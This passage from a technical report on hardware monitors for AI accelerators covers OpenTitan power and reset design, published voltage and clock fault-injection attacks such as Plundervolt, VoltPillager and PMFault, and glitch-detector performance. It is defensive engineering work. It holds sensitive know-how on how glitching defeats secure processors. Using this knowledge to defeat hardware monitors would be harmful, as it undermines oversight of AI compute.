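6. The slow machine waits for a wake-up or reset request.

Step 5 includes isolation because the output wires of an unpowered block drift instead of holding a clean 0 or 1, and the always-on logic could register a drifting wire as a wake-up request. Isolation cells at the boundary hold each wire at a fixed value. Earl Grey turns them on before it cuts the power, and the AST latches the signals it needs at least 30 nanoseconds before that. The cells release the wires only after the power has returned and the sleeping blocks have been reset.

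Waking from deep sleep is nearly a full start-up. The slow machine restores the main supply and the fast clocks. Switching the supply can take up to 200 µs. The fast machine then reads the one-time-programmable memory, checks whether the chip is in a factory, production or repair state, and restarts the clocks to the blocks. Hardware checks the start-up code in read-only memory after every reset, and the processor may run that code only if the check passes. But in the test and repair states, the power manager ignores the result.

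An attacker who can repeatedly put a monitor into deep sleep and wake it gets another chance to attack that start-up each time, without causing a failure that a counter would record. A design that limits failed starts should therefore also limit how often the monitor may wake from deep sleep.

Requests can also get lost in the changeover. In the power manager's source code, reproduced in OpenTitan's test report *Line Coverage for Module*, wake-up and reset requests pass through the slow clock domain, so they must last at least one slow-clock pulse. According to a comment in the code, the power manager does not store reset requests, and a request from a block that is about to lose power may disappear if the chip goes to sleep at that moment. The engineers were unsure whether this mattered, and they worried that a stored request might never clear and would reset the chip endlessly.

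For a monitor, losing a reset request is worse than resetting endlessly, because an attacker who could time the sleep might use it to cancel a reset that the monitor needed. If the accelerator cannot run without the monitor, endless resets keep the accelerator idle, though that is what a saboteur would want.

### When the main supply becomes unstable

Each core supply has a "power-okay" signal, and OpenTitan uses these signals as root resets. When one drops, everything in the corresponding domain resets. These resets are asynchronous, so they do not wait for a clock edge.

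The power manager also checks the main supply's signal and requests a reset if it is low when the supply should be on. OpenTitan's *pwrmgr testplan* calls this reset unconditional, whereas software can disable reset requests from peripherals. The same event also raises an alert. According to a comment in the code, the alert is "functionally pointless" as long as the reset works, but is kept in case an attacker suppresses the reset.

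The check is valid only in states where the power manager has requested the main supply. In deep sleep the signal is low because the chip has deliberately switched that supply off, and a check that ignored this would reset the chip every time it entered deep sleep. Leaving the supply unchecked in deep sleep does little harm to the main domain, which has no data left to corrupt and starts from reset when it wakes. But the check depends on the state machine's record of whether the supply should be on, so a fault in that record could disable the check.

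OpenTitan reduces this risk by encoding the states sparsely, so that most bit patterns match no valid state. If a fault leaves the slow machine in an invalid state, it cuts the main power and isolates the domain. The fast machine responds to an invalid state by stopping the clocks and holding the chip in reset. In both cases the chip does not run again until someone cycles the power or uses the external reset. That is safe for a chip that only guards keys, but a monitor that stops working must also shut down the accelerator.

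If VCC itself falls, the AST immediately stops the three fast clocks and signals the flash memory to protect itself. Stopping the clocks prevents the logic they drive from computing wrong results as the supply falls. The always-on clock is not one of the three, but at 200 kHz it gives its logic far more time to settle in each cycle.

After a supply dip during a flash write, software may not be able to tell what happened, because the power manager treats the dip exactly like an ordinary power-on and records the same cause for both. A monitor with this limitation should treat every restart with that recorded cause as a possible attack on its log.

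A power-okay signal mainly detects sustained supply failures. A voltage dip of a few nanoseconds can corrupt a calculation while the signal stays high, so the monitor also needs faster sensors.

### What the 128-cycle timeout measures

Escalation is the hardware path that turns an alarm into an action such as a reset. On Earl Grey, this path has its own branch of the clock, and if that branch stopped, an alarm would have no effect. The power manager therefore continuously exchanges requests and acknowledgements with the escalation network. If no acknowledgement arrives within 128 power manager clock cycles, the power manager treats the network as off and requests a reset.

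The phrase is ambiguous because the power manager has more than one clock. In the source code, the counter runs on the input called clk_i, which lowRISC's configuration connects to a 24 MHz clock. At 200 kHz, 128 cycles would take 640 µs.

128 cycles ÷ 24 million cycles per second ≈ 5.3 µs.

The whole reaction takes longer than the timeout because the reset request has to cross into the slow clock domain. The verification rules in the source code allow two to three slow cycles for this, or 10 to 15 µs. Including the timeout and a few fast cycles at the end, the reset comes about 15 to 21 µs after the escalation clock fails. In that time, a processor at 100 MHz can run up to 2,100 cycles and an accelerator at 2 GHz about 40,000. The reset can limit what an attacker does with a fault, but it comes too late to prevent a wrong decision in a signature check.

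The timeout is active only while the chip is supplying a clock to at least one block, so it does nothing during sleep. In lowRISC's configuration, the timeout's counter and the escalation network it checks also get their 24 MHz by dividing the same 96 MHz clock. The timeout would detect a stopped branch or a stuck reset, but if the 96 MHz generator stopped, the counter would stop too. The alert handler and the fast state machine also use that source, while the processor has a separate one, so on paper the processor could keep running after they had stopped.

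Stopping one on-chip generator without disturbing its neighbour would be hard. OpenTitan's clock manager also checks in the background for stopped clocks and wrong frequencies, using the always-on clock as the reference. But it reports these faults through the alert handler, which needs the 24 MHz clock to respond. A monitor should count from an independent clock and let the counter assert reset directly. Even the 200 kHz clock would be fast enough, since four of its cycles take 20 µs.

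### The limits of "always on"

VCAON comes from VCC, so the always-on domain loses power when someone unplugs the machine. Protecting against this requires either stored energy or a design in which the accelerator cannot run without the monitor.

The domain also loses most of its protection in deep sleep. According to the AST specification, countermeasures are active in every mode except deep sleep, unless stated otherwise. The always-on logic keeps running in that mode, holding the settings that determine what may wake the chip, counting time, and keeping data in its 4 kilobytes of memory. An attacker could corrupt any of these by disturbing VCC while most of the sensors are off. On a monitor, a corrupted time count could extend a licence, and corrupted memory could damage the log.

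The path from the sensors is also incomplete in deep sleep, because the AST's alert interface takes its reset from the main domain and its clock from the 24 MHz source, and both are off. The specification recommends combining the sensor outputs into a wake-up signal, wired according to how much protection the designer wants during deep sleep, but this helps only if the relevant sensor is still on.

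OpenTitan's other low-power mode, normal sleep, avoids much of this. It stops the fast clocks but leaves the power on.

| | Normal sleep | Deep sleep | What an accelerator's monitor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main domain | Has power, keeps its data | No power, loses its data | Power whenever the accelerator has power |
| Clocks | 200 kHz only | 200 kHz only | A clock fast enough to observe the accelerator |
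| Sensors | Can stay on | Mostly off | Always on, with an always-on alarm path |
| Escalation timeout | Off | Off | On |
| Waking | Fast | Nearly a full start-up | Complete before the accelerator starts |

OpenTitan's processor stops in both sleep modes, so a monitor in either mode could not observe the workload while the accelerator is working. The simplest rule is that the accelerator must go to sleep before the monitor and wake after it. Hardware has to enforce this rule because the attacker may control the software that manages power.

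Putting the monitor into deep sleep would save very little electricity. Chips like Earl Grey may be used in devices where standby power matters, but a one-watt monitor would add less than 0.1 per cent to the 1,200 watts of a B200 accelerator. A monitor with 1/192 of the accelerator's computing capacity might draw about 6 watts if it were equally efficient. In that case, a designer could let the part that recomputes results sleep between checks while the part that watches the clock, the supply and the accelerator stays awake.

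### Is a slow clock safer?

At 200 kHz, a clock cycle lasts 5,000 nanoseconds, and the example path needs only 4 at its normal voltage. A falling supply would probably stop the logic before it made the path too slow for the clock.

Koffas and Vadnala (2022), in *On the Effect of Clock Frequency on Voltage and Electromagnetic Fault Injection*, tested whether slower clocks protect a real chip. They ran three test programs on a small commercial processor, each counting to 10,000 in a different way. They considered a fault successful if the program finished without crashing but produced a wrong number. For the voltage tests, they ran the processor at 16, 90 and 240 MHz.

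The 240 MHz setting produced the most successful voltage faults and the 16 MHz setting the fewest. Faults at 16 MHz required voltage drops about 15 times as long as at 240 MHz, and the longer drops often reset the chip. A reset is much better for the defender than a wrong answer, provided that something detects it. Still, even at 16 MHz, voltage glitches made the processor skip the branch instruction that controlled the loop, which is the kind of fault an attacker wants during a signature check.

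The contrast was sharper in the electromagnetic tests, where two of the three programs failed only at the top speed of 320 MHz. The third failed at every speed. It was too long for the processor's instruction cache, so it had to fetch instructions from an external flash chip, and slowing the processor did not protect that connection. A monitor that runs from memory on its own die avoids this weakness.

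These results come from one chip, built in an old manufacturing process, and the researchers had removed the capacitors that normally smooth its supply. They tested nothing near 200 kHz. The direction of the effect agrees with the timing condition and probably generalizes, but the factor of 15 may not.

A low clock frequency gives no protection against an attacker who can insert extra clock edges. If two edges arrive 3 nanoseconds apart, the example path fails however far apart the other edges are. A slow clock therefore helps only if it is generated on-chip and an outsider cannot replace it.

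A monitor on a slow clock reacts slowly. A 2 GHz accelerator runs 10,000 cycles during one 200 kHz cycle, and a signal takes two or three slow cycles to cross into the slow domain. It would make sense to keep the sleep controller and the timekeeping on a slow clock, run the detectors on a fast one, and let their alarms trigger an asynchronous reset.

Start-up is another good time to run the clock slowly. A signature check that takes 10 milliseconds at 100 MHz would take 62.5 milliseconds at 16 MHz, a negligible delay on a server that restarts once a month. The designer would have to calibrate the glitch detectors for the lower speed. One attack on the RP2350 succeeded because its detectors were calibrated for a faster clock.

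### Why host software must not set the monitor's voltage or frequency

Processors save power by lowering their voltage and frequency when they have little to do, and software often chooses the settings. If the monitor shares a supply or clock with those processors, an attacker may be able to inject faults without touching the hardware. Such an attack is the worst case for the defender because, after the initial research, attacking another 10,000 machines takes almost no extra money or effort, and an inspector who opens them finds no signs of tampering.

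The first attack of this kind, CLKSCREW (2017), targeted the Arm processor in a Nexus 6 phone. Arm's TrustZone keeps sensitive code separate from the phone's ordinary operating system, but both run on the same cores and clock. Software with full control of the operating system raised the clock frequency until the processor made errors while running TrustZone's code. *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) reports that the attack extracted cryptographic secrets and bypassed signature checks, which let the attackers run their own code inside TrustZone. VoltJockey (2019) was a similar attack that lowered the voltage instead.

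Arm's *Platform Security Guide for A-Profile* (2021) advises against giving untrusted software direct access to the reset, clock or power controls. The software should instead send requests to a separate, trusted control processor on the chip, which checks that they stay within safe limits. The limits have to apply to voltage and frequency together, since a short clock cycle and a low voltage that are harmless separately can together cause a fault.

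Plundervolt (2020) extended undervolting attacks to Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protect a program and its data in an "enclave" that even the operating system cannot read. Software with administrator rights lowered the processor's voltage while an enclave was running, which flipped bits in multiplications and cryptographic operations. Two other research groups published similar attacks.

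Intel disabled software undervolting through an update to the motherboard's start-up firmware. It also updated the processor's internal code to include the setting in SGX's attestation, so that remote users could check whether undervolting was still possible. The firmware fix depended on each motherboard manufacturer, and two of the three machines that Chen and colleagues describe still allowed undervolting with the latest firmware. The attestation service would flag such a machine, but its users were safe only if they heeded the warning. A monitor should likewise include its own voltage and clock settings in the reports it signs.

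The fix also did not prevent attacks through hardware. Intel processors set their voltage by sending commands to an external regulator over a three-wire connection, and the regulator does not verify who sent them. Chen and colleagues connected a device that cost about $30 to two of the wires, sent their own commands, and recovered secret keys from enclaves on fully updated machines. The attack on AMD's Secure Processor, published in 2021, used the equivalent connection on AMD boards.

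They also found a new kind of fault, in which a write to memory at low voltage sometimes took effect a few cycles late, so the next instructions used the old value. In one demonstration, a program checked that it would write only to elements 1 to 4 of an array. Because of a late write, the check used an outdated value, and the program wrote to elements 5 to 7 as well. An attacker could use such an error to take over a program whose source code contains no bug, so careful programming alone would not protect a monitor.

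Intel declined to fix the problem, replying that SGX did not aim to prevent "opening the case and tampering of internal hardware". Yet cloud companies had been advertising SGX as protection against insiders, and much academic work assumed it could withstand a malicious cloud operator with physical access. Opening the case is the most obvious attack on a monitor in its owner's data centre, so a chipmaker that used Intel's definition would exclude the main threat.

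PMFault, published by Zitai Chen and David Oswald in 2023, used a third route to the voltage regulator. On many server boards, the regulator also accepts commands over a management bus. Privileged software on the Supermicro boards in the study could reach that bus through the baseboard management controller, a small processor for remote administration. The attack caused faults in SGX enclaves despite Intel's fix, and it could also permanently destroy the processor by raising the voltage. Supermicro issued new firmware for the management controller to address this.

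| Attack | Route to the voltage or clock | What it broke | Fix or advice | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLKSCREW | Clock settings in phone software | TrustZone keys and signature checks | Arm's later advice to check requests in a trusted processor | Each chipmaker has to follow it |
| VoltJockey | Voltage settings in phone software | TrustZone | Same | Same |
| Plundervolt | Voltage settings in PC software | SGX enclaves | Undervolting disabled; setting shown in attestation | Boards without effective firmware; hardware access |
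| VoltPillager | Wires between processor and regulator | SGX enclaves on updated machines | None, as Intel considered it out of scope | The whole attack |
| PMFault | Server management bus | SGX enclaves; the processor itself | New management firmware | Physical access to the bus |

Authenticating commands to the regulator would not be enough. Chen and colleagues point out that the regulator works by switching power transistors on and off, and an attacker could disconnect those control wires and drive the transistors directly. A cloud company could even order motherboards with a glitching circuit built in. Monitoring for forged commands would also fail, since an attacker could cut the connection and send the expected signals to each side.

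Moving the regulator into the chip's package removes the command wires from the board. Intel did this in one generation of processors and later dropped it. The regulator still needs an external input, so it has to cope with an attacker who manipulates that input.

Operators have good reasons to adjust an accelerator's voltage and frequency, and a monitor does not need to stop them. The monitor needs no such adjustment, so it can run at a fixed voltage and frequency from its own regulator and clock generator, with no command that changes these settings after manufacture. If it shares a die with the accelerator, it still needs a separate supply rail, because otherwise any change to the accelerator's voltage would also change the monitor's.

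### Checklist of what to lock

OpenTitan's *Registers* shows that software can lock the power manager's lists of permitted wake-up and reset sources until the next reset. But the CONTROL register, which sets whether the main supply turns off during sleep, locks only while the chip is entering sleep and unlocks when it wakes. Compromised software could therefore always choose deep sleep the next time the chip sleeps.

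Reset requests from peripherals are disabled by default, so a watchdog (a timer that resets the chip if software stops responding) cannot trigger a reset through the power manager until software enables the watchdog's request. New settings also have no effect on the slow state machine until software copies them across with a separate command and waits for the copy to finish.

According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the timer, the watchdog runs on the always-on clock and has a maximum timeout of about six hours. It stops in debugging mode. OpenTitan's *AON Timer Technical Specification* describes an option to pause it during sleep so that it does not wake the processor too early. On a monitor, that option would let an attacker pause the watchdog by putting the chip to sleep.

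| Item | On Earl Grey | On an accelerator's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplies** | | |
| Core supply | VCAON, derived from VCC | Use a dedicated regulator inside the enclosure, with a fixed voltage |
| Analogue and pin supplies | Three, separate from VCC | Monitor each one; make loss of pin power stop the accelerator |
| Main power switch | Software can change it after every wake | Wire it on whenever the accelerator has power |
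| **Clocks** | | |
| Clock sources | On the chip | Keep them there, and accept no frequency commands from the host |
| External clock override | Can replace all four clocks | Disable it permanently before the chip leaves the factory |
| Escalation timeout | Shares a source with the clock it checks | Count from an independent clock |
| **Resets** | | |
| External reset pin | Resets the whole chip | Reset the accelerator whenever the monitor resets |
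| Unstable main supply | Unconditional reset | Keep it unconditional, and store the request until the reset happens |
| Peripheral reset requests | Disabled by default | Enable the watchdog's request, copy the setting to the slow domain, then lock it |
| **Configuration** | | |
| Wake-up sources | Disabled by default; lockable | Enable only the necessary ones, copy the setting across, then lock it |
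| Watchdog | Can pause in sleep; lockable | Turn the pause off, then lock it |
| Sensor calibration | Start-up code copies it from one-time memory | Verify a digest of the values before using them |
| Test and repair states | Ignore the start-up code check | Block any return to them once the monitor is in use |
| State saved outside the chip during sleep | Arm advises encryption and authentication with an on-chip key | Do the same, and reject old copies |

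## Detecting clock and voltage disturbances

A dedicated regulator and an on-chip clock block the easiest attacks on the monitor, but an attacker can still disturb the external supply or fire an electromagnetic pulse at the chip. The monitor therefore needs glitch detectors, which are on-chip sensors that raise an alarm when the clock or voltage leaves its permitted range. *NonSense* (2026), an analysis of tamper sensors on FPGAs (chips whose logic the customer configures), distinguishes between detecting the disturbance, generating an alarm and completing the protective response. Any of these steps can fail independently. For example, if the supply voltage drops fast enough, the response can lose power before it finishes.

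### How each sensor works

A brownout comparator compares a fixed fraction of the supply voltage with a stable reference and trips when the supply falls too low. Designers usually filter its input so that ordinary noise does not trip it. A filter that removes dips shorter than a microsecond also removes a 10-nanosecond glitch, so the comparator detects power collapses well but glitches poorly.

An analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) returns the voltage as a number, so the monitor can record how far the supply voltage moved. Some AMD FPGAs have a built-in ADC that can measure both internal and external voltages, according to *Chypnosis* (2025), a study of attacks that lower a chip's supply voltage. An ADC can miss short dips that fall between samples. If it takes a brief sample every microsecond, it has about a 1 per cent chance of catching a 10 ns dip. If it cycles through six supplies, the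 chance of catching such a dip on a given supply is about 0.17 per cent.

A ring oscillator is a loop of an odd number of inverters, gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The loop has no stable state, so it switches continually, and it switches more slowly when the voltage falls. A counter measures its speed over a fixed window, which averages out short disturbances. If a 10 ns dip slows a 1 GHz ring by 20 per cent, the count falls by only two out of 1,000 in a one-microsecond window. In a 20 ns window it falls by two out of 20, but the sensor can then measure speed only in steps of 5 per cent. *Programmable RO (PRO)* (2021) describes an earlier design that reacts faster because it tracks the ring's phase instead of counting its cycles. That design's rings run through most of the chip to pick up local pulses.

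A tapped delay line, also called a time-to-digital converter, sends a clock edge down a chain of gates and records how far it has travelled when the next edge arrives. Low voltage slows the edge and a short clock cycle gives it less time to travel, so one sensor can detect both kinds of attack. It can take a reading every cycle. IBM's Telum II processor has delay lines with 24 possible readings, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Reducing Voltage Guard Band*. IBM uses them for efficiency, not security. When the voltage droops, the processor issues instructions more slowly, which halves the droop.

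A simpler version sends the same edge down two delay lines and checks which one finishes first. *Latch Based Design for Fast Voltage Droop Response* (2025) describes a test chip that let researchers lower the voltage of one line while the other kept the normal supply. If both lines shared a supply in a product, they would slow down together and the sensor would detect little. *Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits* (2026) reports tests of this chip. The detector's outputs settled within two clock cycles, but the researchers suspected a timing flaw that was worse at 1.2 V than at 1.4 V and that they could not fully explain. The registers inside a sensor must meet the same timing condition as the logic they protect.

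A phase-locked loop (PLL) generates a clock and continually corrects it to stay in step with a reference clock. Its lock signal drops when the two clocks stay out of step. The loop averages over many cycles, so a single short cycle may not affect the lock signal. *Chypnosis* points out that the PLL on an FPGA works as a security sensor only if the user configures it as one.

The last type counts the cycles of one clock during one cycle of an independent clock. With Earl Grey's 100 MHz and 200 kHz clocks, the expected count is 500. A single extra edge raises it to 501, a change of 0.2 per cent, which is less than on-chip oscillators normally drift. The counter can therefore detect a clock that has stopped or runs at the wrong frequency, but not a brief glitch.

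| Sensor | 10 ns supply dip | Lasting supply sag | One short clock cycle | Stopped clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brownout comparator | Rarely | Yes | No | No |
| Sampled ADC | By chance | Yes | No | No |
| Ring oscillator with counter | Only if deep | Yes | No | No, if that clock times the count |
| Tapped delay line | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because no edge arrives to take a reading |
| PLL lock signal | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
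| Two-clock counter | No | No | No | Yes, if the other clock keeps running |

No single row covers every column. A delay line, a brownout comparator and a two-clock counter together do, and the comparator and counter are cheap. (Researchers have also built sensors that detect a frozen clock without needing a clock of their own.)

An electromagnetic pulse can create a glitch partway along the clock tree, the branching network that carries the clock across the chip. A sensor at the clock's source will not detect this glitch. *EM fault injection induced clock glitches* proposes adding two dummy clock branches that normally never switch, so any edge on them must come from a disturbance.

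### Intel's tunable replica circuit

Intel has put a delay-based detector into mass production. *Tunable Replica Circuit for Fault-Injection Detection* (Nemiroff and Tokunaga, 2022) describes how Intel engineers added one to the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME), a small processor in the chipset that serves as the platform's root of trust. InfoconDB's *Fault-Injection Detection Circuits* (2022) calls it Intel's first active fault-injection detection in high-volume products.

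In each test cycle, a register launches a signal into an adjustable chain of gates, and a second register checks whether the signal has arrived on time. If the chain is slightly slower than the slowest real logic, it fails before that logic does. Intel originally developed the circuit to track how chips slow down as they age. It later chose the circuit over separate analogue sensors because it was small, already proven, easy to move to new manufacturing processes and sensitive to several kinds of attack.

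The chain has to match each individual chip, because manufacturing differences make some chips faster than others. Intel calibrates it in three steps:

1. Engineers determine the voltage at which the CSME's circuits start to fail at their fixed clock frequency. They use one value for the whole product.
2. On each chip, a factory tester measures the chain's delay setting at the normal voltage.
3. The tester subtracts a constant, which represents the difference between the normal and failure voltages, and stores the result permanently in fuses.

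To test the calibration, Intel applied voltage dips of many depths and lengths. The detector has to trip on every dip that is deep enough to cause errors but too shallow to crash the chip. It missed some of these dips at the initial delay setting of 84 and caught a wider range at 92.

Nemiroff and Tokunaga concluded that they had set the failure voltage too low. They corrected it and calibrated new chips, which detected glitches of every length tested and raised no false alarms. Intel then used this calibration for all its 12th-generation Core chips. It also hired Riscure, a security laboratory, to attack several chips with clock, voltage and electromagnetic glitches. Riscure could not break the CSME, and the detector caught every glitch that caused a fault.

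This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because an outside team tried to break a finished product. But Nemiroff and Tokunaga did not report the number of glitches or the hours of normal operation, so the results do not give a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. They also excluded attacks that modify the chip's package, such as most laser attacks.

The circuit is known to miss a faster clock when the voltage rises at the same time, because the higher voltage speeds up the chain enough for it to finish on time. Other logic on the chip may still finish late, since a higher voltage speeds up gates more than it speeds up signals in long wires. An independent voltage sensor with an upper limit would detect the voltage rise.

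The replica circuit also loses power whenever the CSME does. That is acceptable for the CSME, but a monitor's sensors must stay on whenever the accelerator can run.

### Measured detection and miss rates

He, Su and Yang (2025) published more detailed measurements in *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation*. Their sensor uses a delay line to copy how long the clock stays high in each cycle. If the real clock's high phase differs from the copy by more than a set tolerance, called the acceptance window, the sensor raises an alarm in the same cycle. A voltage dip also triggers the alarm, because it slows the delay line and changes the copy.

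One classification divides clock glitches into twelve types: two that add a pulse, two that remove one, four that change how long the clock stays high or low within a cycle, and four that shift the clock in time. A sensor that monitors only the high phase detects nine of the twelve, and a second sensor on the low phase detects the other three. Razor, an older technique that detects data arriving just after a clock edge, cannot detect skipped cycles or time shifts.

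The team tested the sensor on chips built in a 65-nanometre process:

| Disturbance | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve clock glitch types, 0.5 ns long | 250 MHz clock, window of 0.4 ns or less | No misses |
| The same glitches | Window of 0.5 ns or more | Length changes and time shifts pass as normal jitter; added and removed pulses still trigger the alarm |
| Added pulses as short as 0.1 ns | Window wider than the pulse | No misses |
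| Voltage dip | 100 MHz clock | Detects 120 millivolts (mV) for 9 ns |
| Radio-frequency ripple on the supply | 100 MHz clock | Detects 60 mV from peak to peak |
| Sudden heating or cooling | From 25 °C to 122 °C or −11 °C | Detects both |
| Slow warming | From −40 °C to 125 °C at 2 °C a minute | No alarm, as intended |

The clock-glitch results come from 100 trials of each configuration. If a configuration has no misses in 100 trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (the upper limit is about 3/n for n trials without a miss). That is far too high if an attacker can try thousands of times.

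After a reset, the sensor takes 7 to 26 cycles to adjust to whatever clock is present, and then follows slow changes to avoid false alarms. It can't detect disturbances during those first cycles, and it would not flag a wrong but steady clock that was present from the start. If someone lowered the supply voltage slowly enough, the sensor might also follow the change while the protected logic drifted towards failure, though He and colleagues did not test this. A brownout comparator with a fixed limit would catch the slow voltage fall, and a two-clock counter would catch the wrong frequency.

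A detection rate measured at one clock speed also may not hold at another. Slides from FDTC (2023), a workshop on faults in cryptographic hardware, describe a digital detector protecting an encryption circuit against electromagnetic pulses. A pulse causes a fault if it arrives during a short interval in each clock cycle. At 100 MHz, that interval was 1.5 to 2.5 ns long, while the detector responded to pulses for 2 to 3 ns and caught every fault. At high clock frequencies, the detector's response window shrank to between 0.6 and 1 ns, and its detection rate was poor. The researchers suspected that a second fault mechanism appeared at those speeds.

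All these figures depend on which glitches the researchers tried. *Writing a Good Security Paper for ISSCC (2025)*, a guide for authors at a leading chip-design conference, calls for either sweeping the full range of reasonable attack settings or testing the worst case, in which the attacker knows the design and tries to evade the sensor. Worst-case testing suits a monitor better, because an attacker who owns the monitor has years to study it.

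### Setting the threshold

An alarm threshold must be below the lowest voltage in normal use and above the highest voltage at which the logic can fail. The earlier example path, with a 5 ns clock and a 0.8 V supply, fails just below 0.69 V. If the supply normally stays within 5 per cent of 0.8 V, its lowest normal voltage is 0.76 V, which leaves 70 mV for placing the threshold. If it varies by 10 per cent, only 30 mV remain, and that margin must also cover the sensor's errors.

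Separate limits for the clock and the voltage can miss a fault caused by the two together. If the clock sensor accepts any cycle longer than 4.1 ns and the voltage sensor accepts anything above 0.72 V, neither reacts to a 4.2 ns cycle at 0.75 V, even though that combination makes the example path fail. A delay line detects it because it responds to signal delay relative to the clock period, which determines whether the path fails, so it is worth using even on a chip with accurate analogue sensors.

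The detection threshold shifts with temperature and age. Gates slow down as they age, so a delay line with a fixed setting gradually becomes more prone to false alarms. The protected logic also ages, but not necessarily at the same rate. Intel says its circuit can report how close it came to triggering, which would let a designer spot this drift before it caused false alarms.

Cold, as well as heat, can interfere with detection. *NonSense* cites an experiment called Chypothermia, in which cooling disrupted a chip's clock generation and sensors and undermined a delay-based defence against low voltage, plausibly because cold usually speeds up gates and can hide the slowing caused by a low supply. A temperature sensor would help to distinguish the effects of temperature and voltage. *NonSense* shows that sensors behave differently under conditions that designers often leave out of their tests,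 but it does not establish how much easier such changes make an attack.

### How many sensors, where, and at what power

A delay line or ring oscillator measures only the rail that powers it. One attack on the RP2350 succeeded through a supply that the chip's detectors did not cover, so the monitor needs a sensor on every rail, including those for memory, permanent settings and analogue circuits. The regulator's input should have one too, because a disturbance may appear there first.

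Voltage and clock glitches generally affect a large area, but an electromagnetic pulse can affect a small one. *NonSense* cites an experiment called GlitchSnipe, in which sensitivity even to voltage glitches varied with position on the chip and with the frequency of the disturbance. He and colleagues suggest arranging sensors for the high and low phases of the clock in an alternating chequerboard.

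The sensor is small enough for a monitor to include many of them. The version for a 28-nanometre process occupies 459 square micrometres, so 40 of them would take up about 0.2 per cent of a 10-square-millimetre monitor.

Power is not a constraint either, as long as the machine is plugged in. The 65-nanometre sensor uses about 0.5 milliwatts at 250 MHz, so forty would use about 20 milliwatts. Earl Grey turns off most of its countermeasures during deep sleep, but there is little reason to do that with these sensors.

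The sensors must use much less power if they have to run from a battery while the machine is unplugged. In *A 54µW Design-Agnostic Clock, Voltage, and EM-Pulse Fault-Injection Attack Detection*, Ray, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) built a detector that saves power by converting timing differences into voltages. A 0.7 watt-hour coin cell could run it for about a year and a half, but could run the 40 digital sensors for only a day and a half. A brownout comparator and a slow two-clock counter also use little enough power to run from a battery, and there is no fast clock to protect while the monitor sleeps.

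### Ordinary AI work can look like an attack

Accelerators are a bad environment for glitch detectors because the computation itself disturbs the supply voltage. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) reports that a GPU's current can change by 2,000 amperes per microsecond or more when it goes from idle to full load. The voltage regulator cannot respond that quickly, so capacitors on the board, in the package and on the chip supply the current until it does. The voltage droops as each group of capacitors discharges, and a slow droop can deepen a fast one if they overlap.

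Designers commonly allow the chip's voltage to vary by 5 to 10 per cent, but real droops can be much larger. *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops* (Jiang, Garrigus and colleagues, 2026) reports industry laboratory measurements in which a GPU's supply voltage fell by as much as 28 per cent during modern workloads, though it does not name the GPU or the workload. The example path fails after a droop of 14 per cent, so a chip that survives a 28 per cent droop must have a wide timing margin or some way to slow its clock.

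The power supplies are far steadier than the voltage at the chip. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) cites Open Compute Project specifications that limit deviations in the output of rack power equipment to about 3 per cent during sudden load changes. Most of the disturbance arises between that equipment and the chip, so a sensor on the circuit board cannot replace one on the die.

Jiang and colleagues also simulated the voltage droops that two language models would cause on an Nvidia A100. Matrix multiplications produced droops of 45 to 120 mV on a 1 V supply, and each run of a model produced two droops of more than 100 mV. How often the power draw fluctuated mattered more than the total power. A 10-watt swing at 35 MHz, the simulated supply network's resonant frequency, disturbed the voltage more than a 100-watt swing at 10 kHz.

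A normal matrix multiplication can cause a 120 mV dip that lasts about 14 ns, half a cycle at 35 MHz. The smallest voltage glitch in He and colleagues' tests was 120 mV for 9 ns, so a sensor on the accelerator's rail could not distinguish the two by depth or length. If an accelerator completed one model run a second, a sensor set to trip at 100 mV would raise 172,800 false alarms a day. Setting the sensor to trip only on dips deep enough to avoid these alarms would also let through many real attacks.

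The owner can make the droops worse on purpose. Jiang and colleagues wrote test programs that switch the GPU between heavy and light work at the resonant frequency. In simulation, these programs caused droops of up to 250 mV, about twice as large as those from the language models. If the monitor shared that rail, its owner could inject faults by choosing what the accelerator runs. The monitor's separate regulator removes this risk and gives its detectors a quiet supply, which allows them a tight threshold. Some noise will still leak through the shared ground, and the designer should measure it with the worst workload available.

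Reducing the droops at their source also helps. Jiang and colleagues cut the worst simulated droop by 20 per cent by staggering the start of parallel tasks. *Proactive power management based supply regulation with online learning* (Tien and Frank, 2026) reports a 59 per cent reduction on a test chip with a processor and accelerators. But a monitor must not depend on such measures if the owner's software can turn them off.

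### The cost of a false alarm

Even an extremely reliable detector produces many false alarms in a large fleet. Suppose 100,000 devices each raise one false alarm per century:

100,000 devices × 1/100 alarm per device per year = 1,000 alarms a year, or about 2.7 a day.

If every alarm destroyed a chip, the fleet would lose 1 per cent of its accelerators each year, which would cost $30 million at $30,000 each. Even a reset can disrupt accelerators that work together. A training job on 10,000 accelerators would have a false alarm every 3.7 days, and losing one accelerator can halt the whole job until it restarts from a saved copy.

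To meet the target of one false alarm per century, a sensor that takes 100 million readings a second can raise only one false alarm in about 3 × 10^17 readings. If the supply noise followed a normal distribution, the threshold would have to be about 8.6 standard deviations from the normal voltage, or 43 mV for a standard deviation of 5 mV. The target applies to the whole device, so if it had 40 independent sensors, each could raise only one false alarm in 4,000 years. Under the same assumption, the threshold would have to be only 2 mV further from the normal voltage.

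Real noise does not follow a normal distribution far from the average. Rare events such as a failing regulator or a lightning strike will probably cause most false alarms, and they may trip many sensors at once. Only long tests can reveal the actual rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a device raises no more than one false alarm per century, an assessor needs about 300 device-years without one, for example 3,600 devices running for a month.

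Repeated alarms are much more informative than single ones. If false alarms are independent, about five of the 100,000 devices will have two or more in a given year, and a device with three or more in a year should appear only about once in 60 years. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts and usually trips the sensor would therefore stand out immediately. A faulty power supply could produce the same pattern, so an inspector would still have to examine the machine.

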